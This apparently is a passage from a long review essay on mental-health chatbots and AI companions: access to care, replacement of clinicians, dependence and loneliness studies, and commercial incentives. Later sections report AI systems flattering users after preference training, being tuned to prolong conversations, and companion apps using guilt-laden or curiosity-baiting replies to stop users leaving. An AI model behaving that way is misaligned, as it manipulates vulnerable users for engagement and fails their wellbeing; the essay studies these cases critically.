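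Critics can therefore object that a program should be compared with the human care the same money would buy, rather than with no care. Sagan's essay contains a good argument for this, although he was defending machines. He complained that people who praised astronauts never asked what machines the roughly $30 billion spent on Apollo and Skylab could have bought. By the same reasoning, a hospital manager choosing a therapy program should ask how many lay counsellors the licence fee would pay for.

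This objection is strong against a health service with a fixed budget. It is much weaker against ChatGPT, because investors and subscribers fund it with money that would not otherwise have gone to clinics. The objection also doesn't help someone who is frightened tonight, since she can't use a service her government has not yet funded.

### Who goes without care, and who uses chatbots

Many people go without treatment. The World Health Organization reported in September 2025 that in low-income countries fewer than one in ten people with mental health conditions receive care, compared with more than half in richer countries. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2023 that half of all American counties had no psychiatrist. Greist told Psychiatric Times that fewer than 10 per cent of people could get to the best behaviour therapists.

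It is less clear that the people using chatbots are the ones who lack care. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI, and almost half of those in severe distress, had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center estimate that 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots for any purpose, up from 33 per cent two years earlier. If a third of those users sought help with their mental health, that would be about one American adult in six.

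Other surveys also find that such use is common, though often occasional. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that a third of about 2,000 people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, but only 4 per cent did so daily. *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) reports that almost one in five adolescents have used chatbots for this purpose.

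In a survey published in November 2025 by the charity Mental Health UK, about two thirds of people who had used a chatbot for their mental health had used a general one such as ChatGPT, while 29 per cent had used one designed for mental health. Many gave ease of access as a reason, and only about a quarter mentioned long waits for treatment. People also often turn to a chatbot for support while using it for something else, as when someone asks for help with an email to their boss and ends up describing the boss.

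So a shortage of therapists explains some of this use, but probably not most of it. Some users already have a therapist, like the man who told ChatGPT things he had kept from his, so the argument that a chatbot is better than nothing doesn't apply to them. Severe distress isn't a reliable sign that someone lacks care, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to be in treatment.

### What people have when they have no therapist

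Whether a program would leave people better off also depends on which one they choose. The favourable trials mostly tested programs built for therapy, and found small average benefits when users had no human support. Woebot, one of the best known of these programs, closed in 2025. General assistants converse far better than Woebot did, but their makers did not design them as a course of treatment. They may do more good than the programs in the trials, or less.

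People without a therapist may still have a family doctor, friends or self-help books. In the REEACT trial, a doctor's usual care worked as well as a program, and in the 1988 phobia trial, a self-help book did. Researchers could test the scarcity argument fairly by randomly assigning people on a long waiting list to a general assistant, a good self-help book or no extra help. They would need to count the people who got worse as well as compare averages, because a chatbot that helps most users a little could still badly harm a few.

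In a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, more respondents thought chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than thought they help (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). This is weak evidence about chatbots' effects, since most respondents have no way of knowing them. But it suggests that many people might refuse a chatbot if a clinic offered one, as three patients refused Colby's program in its hospital trial.

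### Whether programs replace people

Colby, Greist and Darcy all said their programs were not meant to replace therapists. There is no reason to doubt them, but they don't set health budgets. 99% Invisible raises the objection that efforts to expand human care could stall if people come to see a chatbot as a viable replacement for a therapist.

In the trial of Greist's program for obsessive-compulsive disorder, symptoms fell by 6.3 points more with a clinician than with relaxation exercises, and by 3.9 points more with the computer. Suppose that 100 patients need treatment and only ten can see a clinician. Those ten gain 63 points between them. Giving the program to the other 90 adds 351 points, for a total of 414, so a manager might be tempted by it. This is the strongest case for the scarcity argument, because most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have had no treatment.

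Suppose the manager then dismisses the clinicians and gives all 100 patients the program. The total benefit falls only to 390. Keeping the clinicians adds 6 per cent to that total, and they probably account for most of the cost. But the ten patients who lose them get well over a third less benefit than before, and if the clinicians had been treating the hardest cases, the loss could be larger than these averages suggest. The scarcity argument supports giving the program to the 90 but does not support taking clinicians away from the ten, even though the same figures make both decisions look efficient.

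Something like this happened at the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. In 2023, soon after its helpline staff voted to form a union, the association told them it would close the helpline, which relied on a few paid employees and about 200 volunteers. It planned to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa, though it denied that Tessa was a replacement. Just before the helpline was due to close, the association took Tessa offline because it had given dieting advice, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. This left people who would have used the helpline without either service.

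English health services have used a chatbot to bring people into human treatment rather than replace it. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht et al., 2024) reports that referrals to NHS talking therapy rose by 15 per cent at services that adopted a chatbot to ask people about their symptoms and refer them, and by 6 per cent at similar services that did not. Some of the researchers worked for the chatbot's maker, and the services were not randomly assigned. More referrals don't create more therapists, but they make it harder for a health service to claim that there is no demand for them.

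Two cases are too few to show which outcome is more common. Better evidence would come from counting therapist positions and the hours patients spend with therapists at many services, before and after those services adopt chatbots.

Turkle describes another way a stopgap can become the standard offer, even if nobody cuts a budget. People first accept a robot companion as better than nothing, because there is nobody else for the job. Then they notice that it never gets tired or cross, and begin to think it is better than what other people can give. If patients came to see therapy this way, they would stop asking for human care, and a health service could withdraw it without much protest. Current attitudes suggest this has not gone very far. Pew's respondents were sceptical of chatbots, and the participants in Rubin's experiments preferred to wait for a human reply.

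In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy, while letting licensed therapists use AI for administrative and supporting work. The law protects patients whose clinics would like to replace their staff with AI. But it also keeps purpose-built therapy programs from people who have no therapist, even though they can still use a general chatbot like ChatGPT.

### Who gets a person

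Even if programs help, they may mostly go to people who can't afford anything else. Arslanagic-Wakefield, in *Artificial intelligence could turn human contact into a prerogative of the wealthy*, worries that AI could deepen inequality this way. A supporter of Colby can reply that therapy is already unequal, and that giving a program to poor patients who have no therapist narrows the gap. That reply is sound as long as the poor keep whatever human care they have now and the program works about as well for them as for others.

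The second condition is in doubt for companion apps. Stanford (2026), summarising its study of Character.AI users, states that people with limited offline social networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". If so, the chatbots would be worst for the people with the fewest alternatives. But the study surveyed people only once, so it does not establish that the loneliness followed the chatbot use.

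The English referral chatbot had a more encouraging result. Referrals from ethnic minority groups, which the health service had found hard to reach, rose by 29 per cent, about twice the overall increase. But the chatbot was helping those people get an appointment with a human therapist, so we can't tell from this result how they would have fared with only a chatbot.

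## Dependence: attachment, loneliness and displacement

Colby's scarcity argument assumes that using a program does not leave a lonely person worse off. It might leave her worse off if she can't stop using it, or if she no longer calls her few friends. People use the word "dependence" for both outcomes, and also for harmless habits.

Reliance is regular use of something that a person expects to work, such as glasses, or ChatGPT for planning the week. Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular companion, so another one that worked just as well wouldn't replace it. Personal dependence is use that someone finds hard to give up and that harms or displaces other parts of life. Institutional dependence means that a service, such as a clinic, has built a program so deeply into its work that it couldn't operate without it.

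Attachment and dependence can each occur without the other. Many people are attached to a dog and are better off for it, while someone who asks a chatbot forty times a day whether a mole looks cancerous can depend on the chatbot without feeling any affection for it. Hours of use don't distinguish these cases. As *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out, the same amount of use can go with casual enjoyment, with a little extra reassurance, or with a chatbot that has become central to how someone copes with distress.

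If the program disappeared tomorrow, the man with the weekly plan would be annoyed and switch to another assistant. A woman attached to her Replika would grieve, though she might still go to work and see her sister. The man with the mole might not grieve, but he would struggle to think about anything else.

### What the early writers expected

Weizenbaum asked this question mainly about institutions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* he wrote that a computer becomes indispensable once it is so enmeshed in a structure that nobody can remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He thought this was almost true by definition. His more interesting claim was that computers allowed institutions to grow without changing, and that after some years they really couldn't manage without computers. Many people believed that computers had arrived just in time to save banks and government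 offices from being overwhelmed by paperwork, but Weizenbaum argued that these institutions could have changed instead. Welfare offices, for example, might have handed much of their work to neighbourhoods.

A health service that is short of therapists has a similar choice. It can train lay counsellors, as clinics in Zimbabwe did, or buy a program. If it buys the program and lets its therapists go, it will soon be unable to remove the program, because new therapists take years to train. There is little sign of this so far. If English services lost the chatbot that refers people to talking therapy, patients could go back to the telephone. But an alternative can disappear quickly, as it did when the eating-disorders charity closed its helpline.

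Weizenbaum did describe personal dependence in the same book, but in compulsive programmers rather than patients. These young men sat at the console for twenty or thirty hours at a stretch, had food brought to them and neglected their bodies. He compared them to compulsive gamblers. Their power over the machine kept them there, and he didn't predict that patients would behave this way with a therapy program. He did write that people who talked to DOCTOR quickly became emotionally involved with it. That is closer to attachment, but becoming absorbed in a short conversation is very different from forming a lasting bond.

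Turkle came closest to today's worry in *The Second Self* (1984). She thought many people feared both being alone and intimacy, and that the computer offered them a compromise as a companion without emotional demands. "You can be a loner, but never alone," she wrote. But she was describing computers in general, and especially the people who programmed them. The literature up to the early 1990s seems to contain few warnings that a patient might become dependent on a computer therapist.

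Proponents expected programs to make patients more independent. From the early 1970s Slack argued for "patient power", and he wanted computers to help patients make decisions they had been leaving to doctors. MORTON's last session taught people what to do if their depression returned, so they could manage without another course of treatment.

Perhaps few people worried about dependence because these treatments ended. MORTON finished after six weeks, whereas a companion app has no last session and its users carry it with them. Evidence about companion apps bears on Turkle's worry, but it can't refute the proponents' expectation, which was about programs that teach a skill and then stop.

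### Fifteen minutes of company

Talking to a companion can make people feel less lonely for a while. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, recruited 601 people online and randomly assigned them to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with a companion built on GPT-3, and some with another participant. A third group chatted with the same companion but thought it was a person. The others watched YouTube or did nothing. All of them rated their loneliness before and after:

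| Activity | People analysed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Chatbot believed to be a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about seven points among those who knew they were talking to a chatbot, and by about as much among those who talked to a person. Both effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. YouTube viewers also felt slightly less lonely, but the change narrowly missed statistical significance.

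The groups are small partly because the researchers excluded 305 people who failed comprehension checks. Most of them failed a confusing question about what they had been asked, and the results held when the researchers included them all. The researchers also had to drop nearly two thirds of the people they had tried to convince that the chatbot was human, because those people didn't believe it.

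The human in this comparison was a stranger whom the researchers also paid to chat, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. It does support Colby on one point, because people who knew they were talking to a program still felt better.

A separate experiment in the same paper had people talk to a companion every day for a week. In a later essay, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) writes that each session brought relief, but the relief did not build up from one session to the next. In this respect a companion resembles a painkiller, which can be well worth taking but doesn't treat the cause of the pain, and which people may keep taking because the pain comes back.

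The human did better in a longer comparison. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, each student texted with a chatbot called Sam, texted with another first-year student chosen at random, or wrote a short journal entry. The researchers had designed Sam to give consistent support, using principles from relationship research, but students still benefited less from Sam than from a random peer.

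De Freitas objects that the students with a human partner had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that it isn't clear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Both are fair criticisms of the trial as a test of what a chatbot can do. The result is more useful as a guide to what a university should offer lonely students, because meeting in person is part of what a fellow student offers. A student can have lunch with a peer and meet other people through them. A lonely person might lose these opportunities if a chatbot replaced the peer, even if she felt equally comforted after each conversation.

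### Word games and Replika

If AI companions are as hard to quit as some critics fear, people should keep using them after a researcher stops paying them to. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* tested this by assigning 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play *The New York Times*'s word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two Princeton researchers predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games.

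Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people in each group reported whether they had carried on. In the word-game group, 40 had continued to play after the trial and 26 were still playing. In the Replika group, 14 had continued to use the chatbot and only six were still talking to it.

This is good evidence that three weeks with an AI companion doesn't hook the average adult. It is weaker evidence about the people who worry critics, because these participants had signed up for a paid study rather than sought out a companion. The comparison also shows why a habit isn't the same as dependence. Many people do a crossword every day for decades without needing treatment, because it doesn't harm their friendships or sleep. Six people who kept talking to Replika could be a greater concern than 26 who kept playing Wordle, or no concern at all, depending on how the conversations affected the rest of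 their lives.

On average, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. People who were more vulnerable at the start, such as those who were lonely or had low self-esteem, didn't report larger effects than the others.

After one and two weeks, people in the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). By day 21 the difference had disappeared. The researchers interpreted the earlier increase as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would be the opposite of displacement. But they asked only whether participants wanted company "right now", and someone who had begun to miss Replika between sessions might also say yes.

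People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with friends and family. But their scores on a separate measure of social health were no better than other people's. They may have noticed a real benefit that the measure missed, or they may have given Replika credit because they liked it.

### A month and a year

Longer studies are less reassuring, but they are harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

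People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. This held after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so, as in the survey of disclosure to chatbots, another problem could explain both the loneliness and the heavy use.

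The study randomly assigned the kind of conversation people had. Those who had to discuss personal subjects, such as what they were most grateful for, ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also slightly less dependent. So there was no sign that intimate conversation in itself causes dependence. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers adjusted for time spent talking, which the topics had themselves affected.

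Loneliness and time spent with others also fell very slightly across the whole study. The study had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can say whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both.

Participants also spent little time chatting, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, or about 37 minutes a week. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who already used AI socially and reported about five and a half hours of use a week, roughly nine times as much. A trial in which people chat for five minutes a day can't show much about what happens when chatting replaces an evening out.

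Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, instead followed people's ordinary use of chatbots. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Repeated surveys let researchers examine whether a rise in chatbot use tends to come before or after a rise in loneliness.

The result depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more isolated later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected afterwards.

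In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn said it was intuitive that lonelier people would turn to AI, but more surprising that doing so could make their loneliness worse. The first claim is safer, because the second depends on answers to one question and the effect didn't appear on a fuller measure of people's social lives. Chatbots might affect a passing feeling of isolation without changing how connected someone is overall, or the result might be chance. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they hadn't set a specific prediction in advance.

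The order of the changes also doesn't prove that one caused the other, since a failing marriage could lead first to more chatbot use and later to isolation. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* makes the same point more generally and adds that all the measures were self-reported.

### Two stories behind one correlation

*Living with AI Companions* comes closest to directly testing displacement, the idea that chatbots take up time people would otherwise spend together. The study surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The paper presents this as evidence for displacement.

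But the same pattern would appear even if chatbots displaced nothing. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, half become heavy users and half light users. A survey finds that the heavy users spend 8 hours a week with other people and the light users 12.

In the first story, chatbots don't affect anyone's social life, but isolated people like them more. Before chatbots existed, 100 of the 200 people were isolated, spending 5 hours a week with others, and 100 were sociable, spending 15. Seventy of the isolated people and 30 of the sociable ones become heavy users, so heavy users average (70 × 5 + 30 × 15) ÷ 100 = 8 hours. The light users, the other 30 isolated people and 70 sociable ones, average 12.

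In the second story, isolated and sociable people are equally likely to become heavy users, so heavy users and other users both start out averaging 12 hours a week with friends. Each heavy user then gives up 4 hours of that time to talk to a chatbot.

| Weekly hours with other people | Heavy users before | Heavy users at survey | Light users before | Light users at survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely people choose chatbots | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
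| Chatbots displace company | 12 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

A researcher who sees only the survey can't tell which story is true, even if the survey also measures well-being. Suppose each weekly hour with other people raises well-being by a tenth of a point. In both stories, heavy users score 0.4 points lower, and the gap vanishes once the researcher adjusts for time with other people. A statistician could say in either case that less human contact "explains" why heavy users are worse off. But banning chatbots would give heavy users four more hours of company a week in the second story and none in the first.

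The two explanations differ only in how much time people spent with others beforehand, and the Character.AI study measured this only in the second survey. The study adjusted for earlier well-being, which should remove some of the difference between people who were already isolated and people who weren't. But this adjustment can't account for someone who was happy at the first survey, then moved to a city where she knew nobody and started talking to a chatbot most evenings.

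The estimated effects are also tiny. Involvement one standard deviation above average was linked, through less time with others, to well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower. Involvement at the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. The average effect is no reason for alarm, though it could hide serious harm to a few people.

Nearly 63 per cent of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. The researchers applied a standard statistical correction, but it can't recover what the missing people would have said. Other things being equal, those who had used chatbots most intensively were less likely to return, so the study probably lost many of the people most relevant to the question of dependence.

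Some of the study's results count against the idea that companions retain their users. About a quarter of the participants who returned to the study had stopped using Character.AI. People who had named companionship as their main reason for using it were no more likely to continue than people who had used it for entertainment or other purposes. Intensive users were more likely to continue, but that is true of almost any product.

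The best test of displacement would be to take the chatbot away, as economists have done with Facebook. Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a randomly chosen group of users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone, and their well-being improved slightly. Many used Facebook less even after the four weeks ended. The same design would work for companion apps. If heavy users saw more of their friends during a month without their companion, it had been displacing time with friends, but if they watched more television instead, it probably hadn't. Researchers would need to take care with people who have little other support, since a month without the companion could be dangerous for them.

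For now, there is fairly good evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots, but the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier is suggestive at best. The 21-day trial, which randomly assigned people to use a companion, found no displacement, but it tested only ten minutes of use a day. Both effects could also occur in the same person. Someone might turn to a chatbot because he has few friends, then lose touch with those he has. That possibility worries people most, and detecting it would require following heavy users closely for a long time.

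### Whether people become attached

Psychologists usually use "attachment" to mean something stronger than liking. An attached person wants to stay close to the other party, turns to them for comfort when distressed, uses them as a secure base from which to face the world, and suffers when separated from them. The standard example is a small child's attachment to a parent.

In a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues checked research on robots and chatbots against this definition. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that they examined 12 original studies and found that people form meaningful connections with these machines. But the studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers criticise researchers for using clinical terms loosely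 and for grouping together very different technologies, such as care robots shaped like animals and apps that run on language models.

The review also has weaknesses. The records of its original database search did not survive, so the team had to reconstruct and check its set of studies afterwards, and they don't claim that the 12 studies are a complete list. Two of the 12 had not been peer reviewed. More importantly, failing to establish that users are attached doesn't show that nobody is. The review does show that researchers have been claiming more than they measured.

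De Freitas takes the opposite view and argues that users of companion apps show all four signs of attachment. His evidence for them is uneven:

- For staying close, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to it every day, and a survey in which Replika users felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member. Users of ChatGPT, asked the same questions, ranked it below every human relationship.
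- For comfort in distress, he relies partly on the experiments in which a short conversation relieved loneliness. Those participants talked to a chatbot because a researcher told them to, so they can't show that people turn to a companion when they are upset.
- For the secure base, he concedes that the evidence is the most tentative. It consists largely of findings that companions have some effects on the rest of people's lives.
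- For separation, he can point to users' grief after companies changed or withdrew their companions. Replika users also expected to mourn the loss of theirs more than the loss of any other technology they were asked about, though less than the loss of a pet.

The grief is the most convincing evidence of attachment, because people seldom mourn something they merely found useful. Some committed users of companion apps are probably attached in a fairly full sense. There is much less reason to think this of the typical person who talks to ChatGPT about a bad day. Both kinds of user fit the reviewers' conclusion that people's involvement varies widely.

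De Freitas adds an idea that the early critics of computer therapists missed. Attachment concerns the comfort people seek, but people also want to give care, and a companion that seems sad or needy can make them feel responsible for it. A user might then keep returning out of guilt after the conversations have stopped comforting her. If so, reminding her that the program is a machine could help her more than it would help someone who only wants comfort, because people owe nothing to a machine. DOCTOR could not have made users feel this way, because it never mentioned any needs of its own.

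People don't seem to need the mistaken belief that an AI has a mind to become attached to it. Sahandi and Banks sorted their 467 users into five groups, from those who treated the AI mainly as a tool to those with an intimate bond, and found that even deep companionship did not depend on this belief. Three quarters of the participants named a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, as their companion. The deeper the bond, the more people felt cared for and close to the AI, but the groups differed only slightly in general loneliness. Someone can apparently feel real closeness with a chatbot and remain about as lonely as before, perhaps because loneliness concerns the people missing from her life. The data come from a single survey, though, so very lonely people may have formed the deepest bonds and become somewhat less lonely as a result.

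### Whether use becomes a problem

Attachment and dependence can also change separately. In a five-week experiment in 2024, researchers asked one group to talk to an AI about social and emotional matters for ten minutes a day, while another group carried on as usual. Attachment rose in the first group, but dependence did not rise measurably in either.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of the 149 participants a year later. It distinguishes reliance, which concerns whether someone is right to accept what an AI tells them, from problematic use, which a person finds hard to control and which interferes with the rest of their life. Problematic use averaged 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven people scored above the midpoint and nobody reached 4. The group encouraged to use AI emotionally for five weeks in the original experiment no longer differed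 significantly from the other group on any outcome the researchers had planned to compare.

People who had used AI even slightly to escape from problems or relieve loneliness scored about half a point higher a year later than those who hadn't. Suh and colleagues conclude that why people use AI matters more than how often, and that using it to manage feelings is a warning sign.

Part of that result may come from the questionnaires. The scale for problematic use was based on an earlier one that counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom. Anyone who uses AI "to manage my feelings" is likely to agree with such an item, even if the habit is harmless. Greist and Selmi hoped patients would use MORTON to manage their feelings. Better signs of dependence are distress when the program is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down. Suh and colleagues left the items on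 both out of the scale because another questionnaire in the survey measured similar things.

Surveys of enthusiasts are more worrying. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a study of 123 Replika users from social media groups devoted to companion chatbots. Those who thought more highly of their relationship with Replika also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. People who join such groups are probably among the most committed users.

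The low scores in Suh's sample are biased in the opposite direction, because the people who didn't return for the follow-up had been more impulsive at the start and were more likely to have a mental-health condition. Neither study can show how common dependence is among all users, though OpenAI has published its own estimates. Together the two studies suggest that most people who talk to chatbots about their feelings keep control of the habit, and that to understand the exceptions, researchers should study long-standing users of companion apps, whom most of the trials left out.

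## Companions as commercial products

A company that sells a companion app loses a subscriber when a lonely user makes friends and cancels, whereas nobody lost money when a patient finished MORTON's last session.

A therapist is supposed to work towards not being needed. The American Psychological Association's ethics code tells psychologists to end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it. A company that charges by use or by subscription earns more when users stay, whether or not the product still helps them. This conflict of interest means that a company could profit from treating its users badly, but it doesn't prove that any company does so.

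Therapists who charge by the session have a similar conflict of interest, because they lose income when a patient recovers. But a therapist with a waiting list can give that patient's hour to someone else, so she loses little. An app can serve any number of users at once, so it loses revenue when a customer leaves even if another signs up. The therapist also answers to a licensing board, which can revoke her license.

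The strength of the conflict depends on how the company charges. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists Replika's prices as $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or $299.99 for life. The company benefits from keeping monthly subscribers, but it pays for the computing behind every message, so its most profitable subscribers are those who seldom chat. Lifetime subscribers have already paid, so further use only adds costs. Advertising creates the strongest incentive to prolong conversations, because each extra minute is a chance to show another advert.

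### How much the early writers foresaw

The people in the early debate mostly pictured hospitals and universities running these programs, and they wrote little about owners who would profit when patients came back. Sagan's telephone booths, at a few dollars a session, would have given their owner a reason to want repeat visits, but Sagan worried about confidentiality instead. Colby went into business, but he sold Overcoming Depression for a single payment of $200 and earned nothing more however often the buyer used it.

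Of the early writers on computer therapists, Weizenbaum came closest to anticipating companions as commercial products. He asked which organisations would own a technology and what they would do with it, as in his warnings about speech recognition. He also described people who couldn't leave the console and compared them to gamblers. Unlike a casino, though, MIT made no money when people stayed for another night of programming. Weizenbaum doesn't seem to have combined the two ideas and imagined a powerful organisation that profits because people can't leave.

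Turkle later said that machines which seem to need care press people's "evolutionary buttons", in an old recording included in a podcast (Karpas, 2026, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*). The example is the Tamagotchi, a toy from 1996 whose digital creature died if its owner neglected it. The toy's maker had already been paid by then, whereas a companion app can press the same buttons while charging users every month.

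### Training on approval

Developers commonly train a language model on people's preferences. The model writes two replies to the same message, a person picks the better one, and a second model learns to predict such choices and score new replies. The developers then adjust the first model to produce higher-scoring replies. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to write such replies.

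Training can greatly amplify a slight preference for flattery. Suppose people choose a flattering reply over a frank one 55 times in 100. The usual method then scores the flattering reply higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(0.2/β), where β sets how firmly the developers hold the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a model that flattered users half the time would do so about 88 per cent of the time.

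OpenAI saw something like this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days. The Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* describes the result as exaggerated flattery. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Trial users had seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

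A university that trained a model on ratings could also end up with one that flatters its users, so flattery alone isn't evidence of greed. The commercial conflict comes later, when a company has to decide whether to correct a fault that its customers enjoy. OpenAI did correct the flattery in this case.

Companies can also train chatbots directly for longer conversations. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes how the companion app Chai did this. Chai used data on users' behaviour to train a model that scored replies by how likely they were to keep people talking, and the app sent the highest-scoring of several candidates. Conversations became up to 70 per cent longer, and more than 30 per cent more users came back. These results are good for the business, but they don't show whether users are enjoying the conversations or are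 unable to stop.

### Memory and the cost of leaving

An app usually remembers a user by saving notes or passages from past conversations and adding the relevant ones to the model's input before each reply. Users also type in a backstory for their companion, according to Scientific American, which reports that Replika charges for some relationship types, such as partner or spouse.

Memory makes a companion more useful, since users don't have to explain a bereavement again in every conversation. It also makes leaving harder, because a rival app starts without that history. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who move a companion to another platform, or write instructions to restore its old manner after an update. A company that wanted to reduce the conflict of interest could let users export all their conversations and settings, much as patients can have their old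 records sent to a new doctor.

### What happens at goodbye

A user's goodbye is a good place to look for the conflict, because the user has just said he wants to leave. De Freitas and his co-authors studied these farewells in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion, and then send a message such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic.

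Manipulative replies made up 59 per cent of the total on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.AI and 13.5 per cent on Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed for mental wellness, produced none.

Flourish shows that a companion app can do without such replies, but the audit can't establish whether the other apps' replies come from training, developers' instructions or something nobody intended. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a model playing a jealous boyfriend may cling to the user because such characters do so in stories. Chai had trained its models for longer conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of these replies among the five apps that produced them. This counts against the theory that training for engagement explains the whole pattern.

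To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with a plain farewell or one of five lines based on the audit. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read such an exchange and rated, out of 100, how much it would make them want to stop using the app.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Wish to stop using the app |
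|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that manipulative replies to users' goodbyes increased engagement up to 14-fold. That meant 3.6 messages compared with 0.23, and less than a minute and a half of extra time. A hint that there is one more thing to say is also hard to leave unanswered. About three quarters of the people who answered any of the manipulative lines repeated that they were leaving. In the paper's survey of real conversations, only about a quarter of users said goodbye, and these tactics can't affect someone who closes the app without doing so.

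More worryingly, the most effective reply, a hint that made people curious, caused no measurable backlash. People reacted badly to clinging or coercive replies, so a company that tested replies by their effect on sales would drop those and keep the hint. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity but not enjoyment, which makes it hard to argue that users wanted the extra time.

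In these experiments, guilt didn't explain why people stayed, but they had known the companion for only 15 minutes and weren't attached to it. Many were polite to it anyway, and one reassured it, "You have been more than enough." De Freitas predicts that appeals for care will work better on people who are already attached, but this still needs to be tested.

### Replika in 2023

Someone can use a companion moderately, with no harm to the rest of their life, and still depend on its supplier, which can change or withdraw the companion overnight.

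On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to minors. Around the same time Replika removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. De Freitas and his co-authors treat the removal as a response to the order. The company's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that neither the order nor investors had anything to do with it and that she wanted to set safety standards. The timing supports the researchers' account, though Kuyda was better placed to know why the company made the change.

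For *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, Tong (2023) interviewed Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had designated his Replika, Lily Rose, as his wife. She began to rebuff him, and he called her "a shell of her former self". Another user said the company had in effect lobotomised his Replika. Both men described a companion that kept its name but had a different personality.

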